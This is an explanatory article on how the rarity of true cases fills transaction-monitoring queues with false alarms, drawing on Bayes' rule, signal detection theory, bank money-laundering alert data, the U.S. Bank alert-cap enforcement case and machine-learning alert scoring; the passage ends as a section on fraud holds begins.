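# Human review of flagged transactions when almost every flag is false

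## How a flagged queue comes to be mostly false alarms

Transaction monitoring is the practice of checking payments, transfers and trades for signs of crime such as money laundering, fraud or market manipulation. Banks and payment firms handle far more transactions than people could read, so software checks them all and flags a small part for human review. These flags, or alerts, wait in a queue until a reviewer decides whether each one deserves action. People who search X-ray images of luggage, read mammograms or answer security alarms have a related job, examining a long series of items that includes hardly any true cases.

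In many of these queues, nearly every flag is false. A common worry is that reviewers who clear innocent items all day stop judging the cases and just try to get through them. The rarity of the transactions the software is meant to catch is enough to produce such a queue, even when the software is good, as some short arithmetic shows.

### From the pool to the queue

*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) describes the usual arrangement in a bank, where fixed rules raise alerts and investigators decide whether each one is suspicious or a false alarm. If they judge an alert suspicious, they must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), the document a US bank uses to tell the government about a doubtful transaction. A paper on the website of Swift, the cooperative that runs the messaging network between banks, adds a middle option between discarding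 the alert and filing a report, which is to refer the matter to colleagues who check the client's background. Discarding a flag is called clearing it, and sending it further is called escalating it.

Four quantities describe what the software does. The base rate is the share of items that are true cases, and it differs greatly between the whole pool of transactions and the queue. The hit rate is the share of true cases that the software flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. The yield, which statisticians call precision or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are true cases. The yield is also the base rate of the queue, so it determines how often a reviewer sees a true case.

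The yield follows from the other three. Write b for the base rate of the pool, H for the hit rate and F for the false-positive rate. Out of N transactions, bN are criminal and the software flags H of those, which makes bHN true flags. The other (1 − b)N are innocent and the software flags F of them, which makes (1 − b)FN false flags. Divide the true flags by all flags, and N cancels:

yield = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

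This is Bayes' rule, the general formula for converting the probability that a criminal transaction is flagged into the probability that a flagged transaction is criminal. The two sound alike but can be very different.

Suppose software screens 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are criminal. It flags 80% of the criminal transactions and 2% of the 999,000 innocent ones. That produces 800 true flags and 19,980 false ones, so 3.85% of the 20,780 flags are true. Reviewing all of them at ten minutes each would take about 3,460 hours.

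The base rate in this example is an assumption, because nobody can count undetected crimes, but it is in line with what people in the field assume. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) uses a prevalence of about 0.1%, and Mehta, Musgrove and colleagues (2026) write in *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* that the share of illicit transactions is often well below that.

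The table changes one number at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Case | Base rate | Hit rate | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Yield | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 80% | 2% | 800 | 19,980 | 3.85% | 3,460 |
| Crime ten times rarer | 0.01% | 80% | 2% | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% | 3,350 |
| Software misses nothing | 0.1% | 100% | 2% | 1,000 | 19,980 | 4.8% | 3,500 |
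| A tenth as many innocent items flagged | 0.1% | 80% | 0.2% | 800 | 1,998 | 28.6% | 470 |

If crime becomes ten times rarer, the workload hardly changes because almost all the flags were already false, but the share of flags that are true falls by a factor of nearly ten. Detecting every crime would barely raise that share. Lowering the false-positive rate matters far more, though even at a rate of 0.2%, five in seven flags are still false. For half the flags to be true, the software in this example could flag no more than about one in 1,250 innocent transactions.

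At a yield of 3.85%, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each flag sees a true case about every four and a third hours. At 0.4%, the interval is nearly 42 hours, a full working week. At 28.6%, it is 35 minutes.

Simple accuracy is a poor measure of both the software and its reviewers. The software in the starting example is right on about 98% of transactions, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9%. Likewise, a reviewer who cleared the whole queue without reading it would be right on 96% of the flags.

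### Axelsson's argument

The standard statement of the problem in computer security comes from Stefan Axelsson, then a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he argued that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit the usefulness of intrusion detection systems, which are programs that search network logs for signs of a break-in. He expanded the argument the next year in a journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is people's habit of ignoring the base rate when they judge what a positive result means. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

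He then imagined a small installation with a few dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, and it suffers two attempted intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the system catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real. If it catches a more realistic 70%, about 58% are. But with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which most engineers would have been pleased with, only about 2% of alarms are real even if the system catches every intrusion. Axelsson compared the required rate of about 1 in 100,000 with published test results and found that several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. At those rates, between one in ten and one in a thousand alarms would be real. Detectors that looked for signatures of known attacks came closer, though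 he doubted how well those results would carry over to real networks.

He did not expect the problem to ease with time. Faster computers write more log records, and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly, so the base rate would, if anything, fall. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that the fallacy was still in effect and that people in the field still had no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, still treat the base-rate constraint as a primary reason analysts are overloaded.

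Axelsson's numbers are assumptions, as he admitted, and his model counts one kind of intrusion in fixed units of ten records. Neither limitation weakens the argument much, because other figures would give the same result: most alarms will be false as long as true cases are rare compared with the false-positive rate.

### What "a 95% false-positive rate" means

*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* cites "false positives rates around 95–98%" for bank alerts. When the industry gives a rate of 95%, it nearly always means that 95% of the flags are false, which is a yield of 5%. Under the definition of false-positive rate given above, the same figure would mean that the software flags 95% of all innocent transactions. No bank works that way, since the queue in the worked example would then hold some 950,000 items.

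In *Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Alert Scoring*, part of its documentation, the software vendor DataRobot reports a false-positive rate of 90% because 1,436 of 1,600 alerts did not lead to a SAR. This calculation divides by the number of alerts, whereas the statistical definition divides by the number of innocent transactions, the vast majority of which never raise an alert.

The share of flags that are false can be much larger than the share of innocent transactions that are flagged. With a base rate of 0.1% and a hit rate of 80%, a queue that is 95% false comes from software that flags about 1.5% of innocent transactions. Both percentages describe the same system, so a manager who compares one firm's figure with another's may be comparing different quantities. Even a careful writer like Axelsson mixes the two, defining the false alarm rate in the statistician's way but writing on the next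 page of "a 50% false alarm rate" when he means that half the alarms are false.

A paper by Mehta and colleagues, from the investment firm Vanguard and other organisations, uses "false-positive rate" in both senses. It opens with the industry's complaint that false-positive rates often exceed 95%, meaning the share of alerts that are false. It then reports that half the alerts from one of the researchers' own models are genuine "at a 15% false-positive rate", meaning the share of innocent accounts that are flagged. The two rates therefore can't be compared to show how much the model reduced false alarms. The researchers state clearly that 20% of the test data were suspicious, and their figures imply that the model flags about 60% of suspicious accounts. If it flagged the same shares of suspicious and innocent accounts in a pool where one account in a thousand is suspicious, the proportion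 of alerts that are genuine would fall from 50% to 0.4%.

The percentage of flags that are false can also make a large improvement look small. DataRobot's documentation describes a hypothetical bank that eliminates 70% of its false positives without losing any suspicious activity. In the starting example, that would cut the false flags from 19,980 to about 6,000 and save two thirds of the reviewers' hours, but the share of flags that are false would only fall from 96% to 88%.

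The yield a bank reports also depends partly on how well its investigators review the flags, because the bank knows which flags they escalated but not which were true. If they miss true cases, the reported yield falls and the software looks worse than it is.

### Software and reviewer together

The system catches a criminal transaction only if the software flags it and a reviewer then recognizes it as criminal. Its hit rate is therefore the software's hit rate multiplied by the reviewer's hit rate on the criminal transactions that reach the queue. If the software catches 80% and the reviewer catches 70% of those, the system catches 56%. Of the 1,000 criminal transactions in the example, the software misses 200 and reviewers mistakenly approve another 240. If staff can open only half of the flags, chosen without regard to risk, the system catches 28%.

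The same multiplication also helps the innocent, because review clears most false flags. A reviewer who wrongly escalates 5% of the false flags sends on 999 of them along with 560 true ones, so about 36% of escalated cases are real, compared with 4% of all flagged cases. This increase is the reason for having human review.

Software designers generally have to set a threshold for flagging. A lower threshold catches more crime but also flags more innocent people. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which concerns attackers who misuse programs already installed on a computer, gives the usual reason for setting it low. The researchers found far more false positives than they had expected and attributed the excess to the base rate, but they still preferred giving analysts more false alarms to sift through to risking a missed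 attack.

That preference makes sense as long as the analysts review a long queue as accurately as a short one. Suppose the bank in the example loosens its software so that the hit rate rises from 80% to 90% and the false-positive rate doubles to 4%. The queue grows to nearly 41,000 flags. If the reviewer's accuracy doesn't change, the system now catches 63% of crime instead of 56%. But if the longer queue, with its larger share of false alarms, lowers the reviewer's own hit rate from 70% to 62%, the gain disappears and the bank has paid for twice the work. Only data on reviewers' performance can show whether their hit rate falls like this, and by how much.

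### Telling skill from caution

The hit rate is a poor measure of reviewers, because someone who escalates every flag has a hit rate of 100% and is no use. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates how well a reviewer can tell true cases from innocent ones from how willing the reviewer is to escalate.

The theory supposes that every item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence. True cases give more on average, but the amounts vary, and the strangest innocent payments look worse than the tamest criminal ones. The reviewer says yes whenever the evidence passes a certain level. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from true cases and the average from innocent ones, in units of standard deviation. The criterion, written c, is how far the reviewer's cut-off lies from the point midway between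 those averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H and F are the reviewer's own hit rate and false-positive rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards "no".

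The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a person who says yes to 84% of true items and 16% of innocent ones. That person's d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2, and c is 0. If the same person becomes more cautious by one standard deviation, the hit rate falls to 50% and the false-positive rate to about 2.3%, so c rises to +1 while d′ stays at 2. On the worked queue, the balanced reviewer would escalate 672 true flags and about 3,200 false ones, while the cautious reviewer would escalate 400 true flags and about 460 false ones. The cautious reviewer is just as good at telling crime from ordinary business but misses 272 more criminal transactions.

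The cautious reviewer may well be right to use a high criterion when true cases are rare and investigations are expensive. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calculates the best criterion from the probability of a true case, the sensitivity, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. The distinction between criterion and sensitivity matters in practice because the remedies differ. A bank can move a criterion by changing instructions or incentives, but poor sensitivity requires something else, such as training or better information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which applies signal detection to people who supervise AI systems, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are available to them from whether they notice those cues. For example, an investigator who cannot see where the money went next will have a low d′ no matter how hard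 he looks.

Software also has a d′, which is about 2.9 for a hit rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. Under the usual assumptions, this corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of 0.98, meaning that the software would rank a randomly chosen criminal transaction above a randomly chosen innocent one 98% of the time. That is an excellent score, yet 96% of the same software's flags are false. For this reason, *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* also reports alerts per 10,000 transactions as a measure of the investigators' workload. In the worked example, that figure is 208.

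The formulas need care when true cases are scarce. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ measures sensitivity alone only if the evidence from both kinds of item is normally distributed with the same spread. Otherwise, it also changes with the criterion. A hit rate of exactly 0% or 100%, which can easily occur in a test with few true cases, has no finite z. The common correction counts ten hits out of ten as nine and a half, which makes d′ calculable, but the estimate of the hit rate still rests on only ten items.

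With these measures it is possible to say more exactly what people might mean when they say that a queue of false alarms wears reviewers down. Four different claims hide in the phrase, and each needs its own evidence:

- Reviewers who rarely meet a true case may shift their criterion and demand more evidence before they escalate, so that they miss more crime with their sensitivity intact.
- Reviewers may detect less as a session goes on, which Ndichu and colleagues express as the difference between an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift and at some later hour.
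- Reviewers may come to distrust the alarms and stop treating a flag as evidence of anything, as Axelsson believed security officers would, although he knew of no experiment on intrusion detection that had tested it.
- The queue may simply hold more work than the staff can do, in which case some true cases go by without any decision, good or bad.

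## Bank money-laundering alerts

Banks' money-laundering teams count the alerts they open and the reports they file but seldom learn how often their decisions were right, so their records measure workload much better than judgement.

### From rule to report

An alert starts with a rule, such as a limit on the cash an account can take in over a week before someone has to review the account. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) describes the process at a European bank, drawing on 23 interviews with investigators, planners and developers. The bank ran its transactions through 70 to 100 rules and stored the resulting alerts in batches. Coordinators, many of them former investigators, estimated how many people each batch needed and gave every investigator a list and a deadline. The investigator either cleared an alert, with a written explanation, or passed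 it to a more experienced team. That team could combine several alerts into one case, and it reported to the authorities whatever it did not close.

American banks follow much the same process. They send their SARs to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to a statement of facts agreed between the U.S. Department of Justice and the parent company of U.S. Bank, a bank must file when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that someone is trying to evade the law, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank doesn't have to establish that anyone committed a crime.

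The same document describes the first review of one alert. In April 2011, U.S. Bank's software flagged a series of cash withdrawals from an account associated with the brother of Scott Tucker, who ran a large payday lending business. An analyst looked at about three months of activity and found 17 withdrawals of between roughly $1,000 and $250,000, along with repeated payments of $50,000 from Tucker's lending companies. The analyst sent the local branch questions about the customer's business and the purpose of particular transactions. A branch employee missed the deadline and then wrote that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". The analyst redirected the questions to another division. With a 30-day limit approaching and no answer, the analyst closed the alert without filing a SAR. The answer arrived later, on June 7, and did not explain the withdrawals.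 In 2017, a court convicted Tucker of racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering.

The analyst asked sensible questions, but the people who could have answered them had a commercial reason not to. Nothing in the account suggests that the analyst had stopped paying attention, so the case shows that an investigator can review a true alert properly and still clear it. Prosecutors picked this case because it went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often alerts end this way.

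### How many alerts become reports

*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, has one of the clearest counts. It covers eleven banks and credit unions, including a community bank with between $501 million and $600 million in assets. That bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Sixty led to an investigation and nine to a suspicious activity report (SAR), or about one SAR for every 780 alerts. One employee reviewing all the alerts would have found a reportable case about once every six weeks.

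Reviewers at this bank cleared more than 99% of alerts at the first look, and 15% of the investigations that followed ended in a SAR. GAO put the bank's cost at $4,088 per SAR, including monitoring and investigation, or about $37,000 for the year. That is a little over $5 for each of the 7,000 alerts, enough for a few minutes of staff time. Across eight of the eleven banks, monitoring and investigating alerts accounted for about 83% of spending on suspicious activity reporting, and completing and filing the SARs for only about 7%.

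Costs at the other banks in GAO's sample ranged from about $300 to about $18,000 per SAR, so no single figure could represent them all. At the low end, most cases involved customers who split up cash deposits to stay under a reporting limit, and each took less than two hours. At the high end, a bank filed two SARs about possible fraud involving older customers and spent about 80 hours on each. GAO states that its sample does not represent the industry.

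For the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, nineteen large member banks reported that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), a ratio of about 4%. This ratio only approximates the share of alerts that led to a SAR. Some SARs begin with a tip from a branch employee, which makes the ratio too high, and investigators often combine several alerts into one SAR, which makes it too low. The institute lobbies for lighter rules and has an interest in showing that the current ones are wasteful, but the totals would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that most alerts do not lead to a SAR.

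These counts can be used to check the common claim that 90 to 98% of alerts are false. Research papers mostly repeat the claim from earlier publications. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, by researchers at the software company Feedzai and the University of Porto, takes its "95–98%" from a 2021 publication by Lannoo and Parlour. Gerlings and Constantiou give the same range but credit it to a 2020 publication by Han and colleagues, which they cite again a few pages later for "over 90%". Neither of the two citing papers measured the range, but the Feedzai researchers had data from a real bank, in which fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts were suspicious.

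| Where the figure comes from | Items counted | Share leading to a SAR | Share "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's community bank, 2018 | About 7,000 alerts | 0.13% | 99.9% |
| Feedzai's unnamed bank, about one year | Alerted accounts, day by day | Under 3% | Over 97% |
| Bank Policy Institute's 19 banks, 2017 | About 16 million alerts | About 4% | About 96% |
| Sample data in DataRobot's documentation | 1,600 alerts | About 10% | About 90% |

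The range fairly describes what large banks report in total, but there are big differences between banks and, as the U.S. Bank case shows, between rules at the same bank. The figures also use different denominators, which can be alerts, accounts or customers. They all count a true case as a false alarm if an investigator wrongly cleared it.

### How U.S. Bank shortened its queue

U.S. Bank had too many alerts, so it limited how many its software could produce. Regulators and prosecutors penalised the bank in 2018, mainly for conduct between 2009 and 2014, and both published documents that describe the effects of the limits in unusual detail.

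The bank used two tools. One, which it called the Security Blanket, scored every transaction monthly on how unusual it was for that customer. The other, called Queries, was a set of 22 rules for detecting specific signs of crime. On the software vendor's recommendation, the bank had the Security Blanket produce a fixed number of alerts each month, regardless of how many payments were unusual. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew.

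One argument for this cut was that the Queries were more likely to detect suspicious activity and deserved the investigators' time. But the bank also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts. According to an internal note quoted in FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), it did so because the number of alerts worked was "based solely on staffing levels". The bank had between 25 and 30 investigators for much of the period, and only about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion.

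The officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering program asked for more staff. In a December 2009 memo, he projected that SARs for the year would be 47% higher than in 2007 and enquiries from law enforcement 123% higher, while staff had grown by 15.6%. He described the team as "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting. He got no reply and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators. When employees proposed a database that would have generated 340 alerts a month from subpoenas and other legal papers, he told them it was not practical until there were staff to handle the alerts.

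The wire-transfer report for June 2013 flagged over 57,000 customers, some of whom may appear in it more than once, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing them all would have taken 30 investigators about two months of full-time work. The bank could not have done this, so it selected some by a method it called triage. It had no document explaining the method until its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked about it in April 2014.

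The bank's 90-day rule was an even blunter limit. Once an account had set off an alert, the Queries could not flag it again for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked and even if the earlier alert had led to a SAR. Such a rule makes sense as a way to avoid reviewing the same payments twice, but it also kept the Queries from flagging new activity in accounts that had already attracted suspicion. When the bank reviewed three sample Queries in 2013, it found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that it classed as "productive".

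#### Testing below the line

The bank knew from below-threshold testing that its caps were cutting off real cases. In this testing, investigators sample items that fall just short of triggering an alert and review them as if they had been flagged. The share that leads to a SAR is the yield of the extra alerts a bank would get by lowering its threshold slightly. This yield is what matters for setting the threshold, and the average yield of the existing queue is a poor substitute. A queue that is 95% false overall may still have many real cases just below the threshold if one productive rule is capped and a dozen useless ones are not.

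By October 2009, investigators at U.S. Bank had tested 47 items that lay less than 10% outside the threshold, and 17 of them had led to a SAR. The memo to management gives this share as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. With so few items, the true share could have been between about 24% and 50%, but even 24% is six times the overall ratio of 4% that large banks reported. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported higher SAR rates, which had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year on the four Queries tested. FinCEN gives the average across the items reviewed as 50%.

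Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had too few investigators to handle the extra alerts. In April 2012, the bank stopped the testing instead. The reason given in the minutes was that a "majority" of the customers found through the testing would eventually cross the threshold and get a review anyway. The Justice Department calls this explanation a pretext. The bank based it on a small sample in which fewer than half had crossed, and ignored how long the rest would go on moving money in the meantime.

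A new anti-money-laundering officer ordered the bank to stop limiting Security Blanket alerts, but the caps did not end immediately. In February 2013 his staff replaced the fixed number of alerts with a fixed score, which they chose to produce about 500 alerts a month, the same number as before.

#### The look-back

After a consent order in 2015, the bank reviewed its transactions from the six months before it fixed each problem. The review produced another 24,179 alerts and 2,121 SARs, covering transactions worth about $719 million. The caps account for only part of these totals, because the bank had also failed to monitor Western Union transfers by non-customers and had widened the coverage of some Queries. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late SARs, covering over $318 million of activity, to the suppression of alerts.

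About 8.8% of the look-back alerts led to a SAR, compared with around half of the items in the below-threshold tests. This gap is expected because the tests took items from just under the threshold on four Queries, while the look-back reached further down and covered many more kinds of transaction. The results suggest that yield falls as a bank moves further below the threshold, and that U.S. Bank had set its cutoff well above the point where alerts stopped being worth reviewing. However, a bank under investigation for filing too few SARs has every reason to file when in doubt, so some of the 2,121 SARs from the look-back may not have been filed in a normal year.

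U.S. Bank could sensibly have shortened its queue of alerts by testing every rule and moving investigators' time from the rules that found nothing to those that found something. It ran the test but ignored the result. By 2018, it had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, about seven times as many as in 2012.

The case offers little evidence about how well reviewers did their work, though it is often taken as an example of reviewers overwhelmed by false alarms. The caps kept the transactions from reaching an investigator at all. When investigators did see the ones just below the cutoff, they recommended a SAR for about half of them, which suggests they had not given up expecting to find anything. The failure was in the decision about how much to review, and the people who made it had their own incentives, including saving on salaries. The chief compliance officer discouraged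 his successors from lifting the caps or disclosing them to the regulator, and he removed references to them from a presentation to the chief executive.

### Why a SAR is a poor measure of truth

Every yield in this section depends on counting a suspicious activity report (SAR) as a true case, because banks have little else to count. A SAR passes on a suspicion, and someone else decides what to do with it. The Bank Policy Institute points out that it is not a judgement that a crime took place.

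Banks also have reasons to file reports that they do not expect to be useful, a practice known as defensive filing. Suppose an unnecessary SAR costs a bank an amount F, and failing to file a necessary one costs it M in penalties and legal trouble. If p is the probability that the case deserves a report, filing is the cheaper choice whenever pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed report costs 99 times as much as an unnecessary one, the bank should file whenever it sees at least a 1% chance that a report is due. In signal detection terms, penalties of that size lower the bank's criterion without changing its sensitivity.

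Banks complain that supervision has the same effect. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, Baer argued to the Senate Banking Committee that examiners do not know about a bank's successes and so concentrate on what they can count, such as computer alerts and SARs. He was speaking for the industry, and it is hard to establish how common defensive SARs are because they look like any others. But the U.S. Bank penalties show that the fear behind them is reasonable.

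An individual investigator may face the opposite incentive. Clearing an alert can take minutes. The Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* reports that completing a SAR took an average of 21.41 hours in a Bank Policy Institute survey, about ten times FinCEN's estimate. Even if the survey exaggerates, each escalation leaves an investigator on a deadline less time for the remaining alerts. A bank could therefore be filing too many reports on the cases it investigates while its first reviewers escalate too few alerts, and the published totals would not reveal this.

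Feedback from law enforcement could settle which it is, but banks receive little. The American Bankers Association says a bank typically "hears nothing more" after filing a SAR, and GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) largely supports this. FinCEN had been giving individual banks feedback on their reports since 2017, and some law enforcement agencies held briefings, but both were irregular and reached relatively few institutions. GAO recommended a mechanism for regular feedback and has since closed the recommendation as implemented, partly because FinCEN was planning a new liaison office to provide it. Lack of feedback may also affect how reviewers set their criterion, which laboratory experiments can test with fewer confounding factors than a bank can.

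The limited evidence on whether SARs are useful seems mixed. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the median bank that tracked follow-up enquiries from law enforcement received them on 4% of its SARs. Yet the ABA Banking Journal reports that more than 87% of the cases that the tax service's criminal investigators recommended for prosecution over two years had a related filing. It also reports that 16% to 40% of FBI investigations in fiscal 2024, depending on the crime, were linked to a filing. The journal's figures count routine reports of large cash transactions as well as SARs.

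The two sets of numbers are compatible because reports vastly outnumber investigations. Most investigations can draw on a report even if few reports lead to an investigation, just as a good detector can produce a queue of false alarms. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million SARs in fiscal 2024. The 4% also leaves out uses that banks never hear about, since an agency with access to FinCEN's database can read a SAR without contacting the bank that filed it. GAO found that agencies searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018. A better estimate would need data on which reports mattered. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the whole system, complains that FinCEN still has not released the full data needed to evaluate it.

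### The 2026 proposal to direct effort by risk

On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed new rules for money-laundering programs that would change some of these incentives. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, describes the proposal as a shift from largely technical compliance to a model based on risk and effectiveness. Banks would include FinCEN's stated priorities in their risk assessments and put more resources into higher-risk customers and activities. Regulators would focus more on "significant or systemic" failures and less on isolated or technical ones. According to Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, other supervisors would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice so that it could review an enforcement action, and the proposal includes steps to support banks that adopt artificial intelligence.

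The proposal is not yet final. Three other federal regulators joined FinCEN in April, and the Federal Reserve followed with a matching proposal on July 7. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described all the rules as proposed. If FinCEN keeps to the schedule given in JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), banks would have about a year to prepare after a final version appears.

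In the formula for defensive filing, a lighter penalty for an isolated miss means a smaller M. If M fell from 99 times the cost of an unnecessary report to 19 times, the bank would file when the chance of a real case reached 5% instead of 1%. It would send fewer weak reports but also miss some real cases. The proposal encourages banks to make this trade more deliberately.

The proposed change would not have excused U.S. Bank. FinCEN had already faulted the bank in 2018 for failing to monitor by risk, and a cap on alerts based on staff numbers is not risk-based under either wording. A bank that wanted to review fewer alerts under the proposal would still need something like below-threshold testing to show that it was dropping the right ones.

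### Software that clears alerts

Many banks would like to shorten the investigators' queue by adding a second program, a model trained on past investigations that scores each alert the rules produce. The bank can then hide the lowest-scoring alerts from investigators or have them start with the highest-scoring ones.

The Feedzai researchers tested the first option on about half a million alerted transfers between 400,000 accounts. They trained their models on the oldest 60% of the data, tuned them on the next 10% and tested them on the most recent 30%. They chose in advance to remove 80% of the false positives, and found that the model still kept over 90% of the suspicious accounts.

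That depended on the data the model was given. With only an account's own history, such as how much it had sent and received over the past week or month, the best of 50 models kept close to 80% of the suspicious accounts. Adding counts of counterparties for each account and its neighbours raised this to about 91%. Adding links to accounts already known to be suspicious raised it to about 95%, but only if the bank knew the outcome of every earlier investigation straight away. Investigations take weeks, and after allowing for the delay, the researchers concluded that the simple counterparty counts were the better choice. The realistic loss is therefore around 9% of the suspicious accounts.

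Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerted accounts, of which 300 (3%) are suspicious. The model would pass on 273 of the suspicious accounts and 1,940 of the 9,700 innocent ones, shrinking the queue by 78% and raising the suspicious share from 3% to about 12%. Investigators would never see the other 27 suspicious accounts. If they catch 70% of the suspicious accounts that reach them, they would find 210 in the full queue and 191 in the short one. The model would increase the number of crimes detected only if the shorter queue, with its higher share of suspicious accounts, helped investigators catch more than about 77% of those that reach them, or if the bank was never going to review the whole queue. The second condition clearly held at a bank like U.S. Bank in 2013.

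The study was limited to stored data from one bank, was run by a company that sells such software, and counted a transaction as suspicious if it had been part of a SAR. The model therefore learned to predict what investigators had reported, including their mistakes. If they habitually cleared a certain kind of crime, the model would learn to keep such cases from reaching them. The researchers also marked both the sending and receiving accounts in a suspicious transfer as suspicious, so suspicious accounts always came in connected pairs. This may have made the links between accounts look more informative than they would be in an ordinary investigation.

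The European bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied went further and tried such a model on live alerts, with much more modest results. The model scored alerts from the less complex rules and closed those with the lowest scores, which cut the investigators' workload by about 20%. A separate team checked the closed alerts. This amounts to below-threshold testing, and it is the only way to find out what the model was missing. The investigators noticed that they had less work and that the remaining alerts were harder.

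In a second trial, the bank showed investigators the model's scores instead of closing alerts automatically. One investigator said of the priority labels that "this influences me quite a bit", and another worried about a mental bias towards closing low-scoring alerts. Some planners used the scores without knowing what they meant. Relying on a score that is usually right is reasonable and saves time, but in the few true cases with low scores, it may lead an investigator to dismiss a problem they might otherwise have caught. Gerlings and Constantiou relied on interviews, so they can report that the labels influenced people, but not how many decisions changed or whether those changes were improvements.

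### How accurate the investigators are

None of this evidence shows whether an investigator with a 1% yield misses more crime than one with a 10% yield, or whether investigators review the last alert of the day less well than the first. GAO counted outcomes but didn't check the alerts that the community bank had cleared. The tests at U.S. Bank examined where the thresholds lay, and the European interviews recorded what investigators thought of their tools. Support for the claim that false alarms dull bank investigators' judgement has to come from other kinds of work.

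Measuring reviewers' accuracy by having a second person re-read a sample of cleared alerts takes a lot of work when few alerts are reportable. If GAO's community bank had 13 reportable cases among its 7,000 alerts in 2018 and its reviewers found nine, their hit rate would be a poor 69%, and the four missed cases would be among 6,991 cleared alerts. A second reader would have to go through about 1,750 cleared alerts, on average, to find each one. The bank would need dozens of missed cases to tell whether reviewers miss more in the afternoon than in the morning. Planting known cases in the queue would be far quicker, because the bank would already know the right answers.

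Banks could use their existing records to check whether workload affects how investigators handle alerts. Coordinators at the European bank already tracked how many alerts each investigator closed and escalated under each rule. One investigator there said that unless the model took some of the work, the team would have too many people in the first 10 to 12 days of the month and then leave them idle. A bank with such swings could compare how often the same investigator escalates similar alerts in busy and slack weeks. A lower rate in busy weeks would show that workload affects decisions, but not whether the extra alerts closed in those weeks were true cases or false alarms that a less hurried investigator would have escalated.

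## Payments held for fraud and sanctions checks

A money-laundering alert usually concerns payments that have already gone through. Fraud and sanctions checks can hold a payment before it leaves, until someone decides whether to release it. Fraud reviewers check whether a thief is using the customer's card or account, or the customer has fallen for a scam. Sanctions reviewers check whether anyone involved is on a government list of people and firms that banks may not deal with.

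### How a payment comes to be held for fraud

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online retailer screens orders. A model scores every order from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves orders that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the orders in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules pick out. They see the addresses, the goods, the location of the buyer's computer and the card's history, and they approve the order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

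The upper threshold removes the most obvious fraud from the queue, so people review the orders the model classifies with the least confidence. Even so, 15% of the orders in this middle band were fraudulent, several times the share of bank money-laundering alerts that lead to a report.

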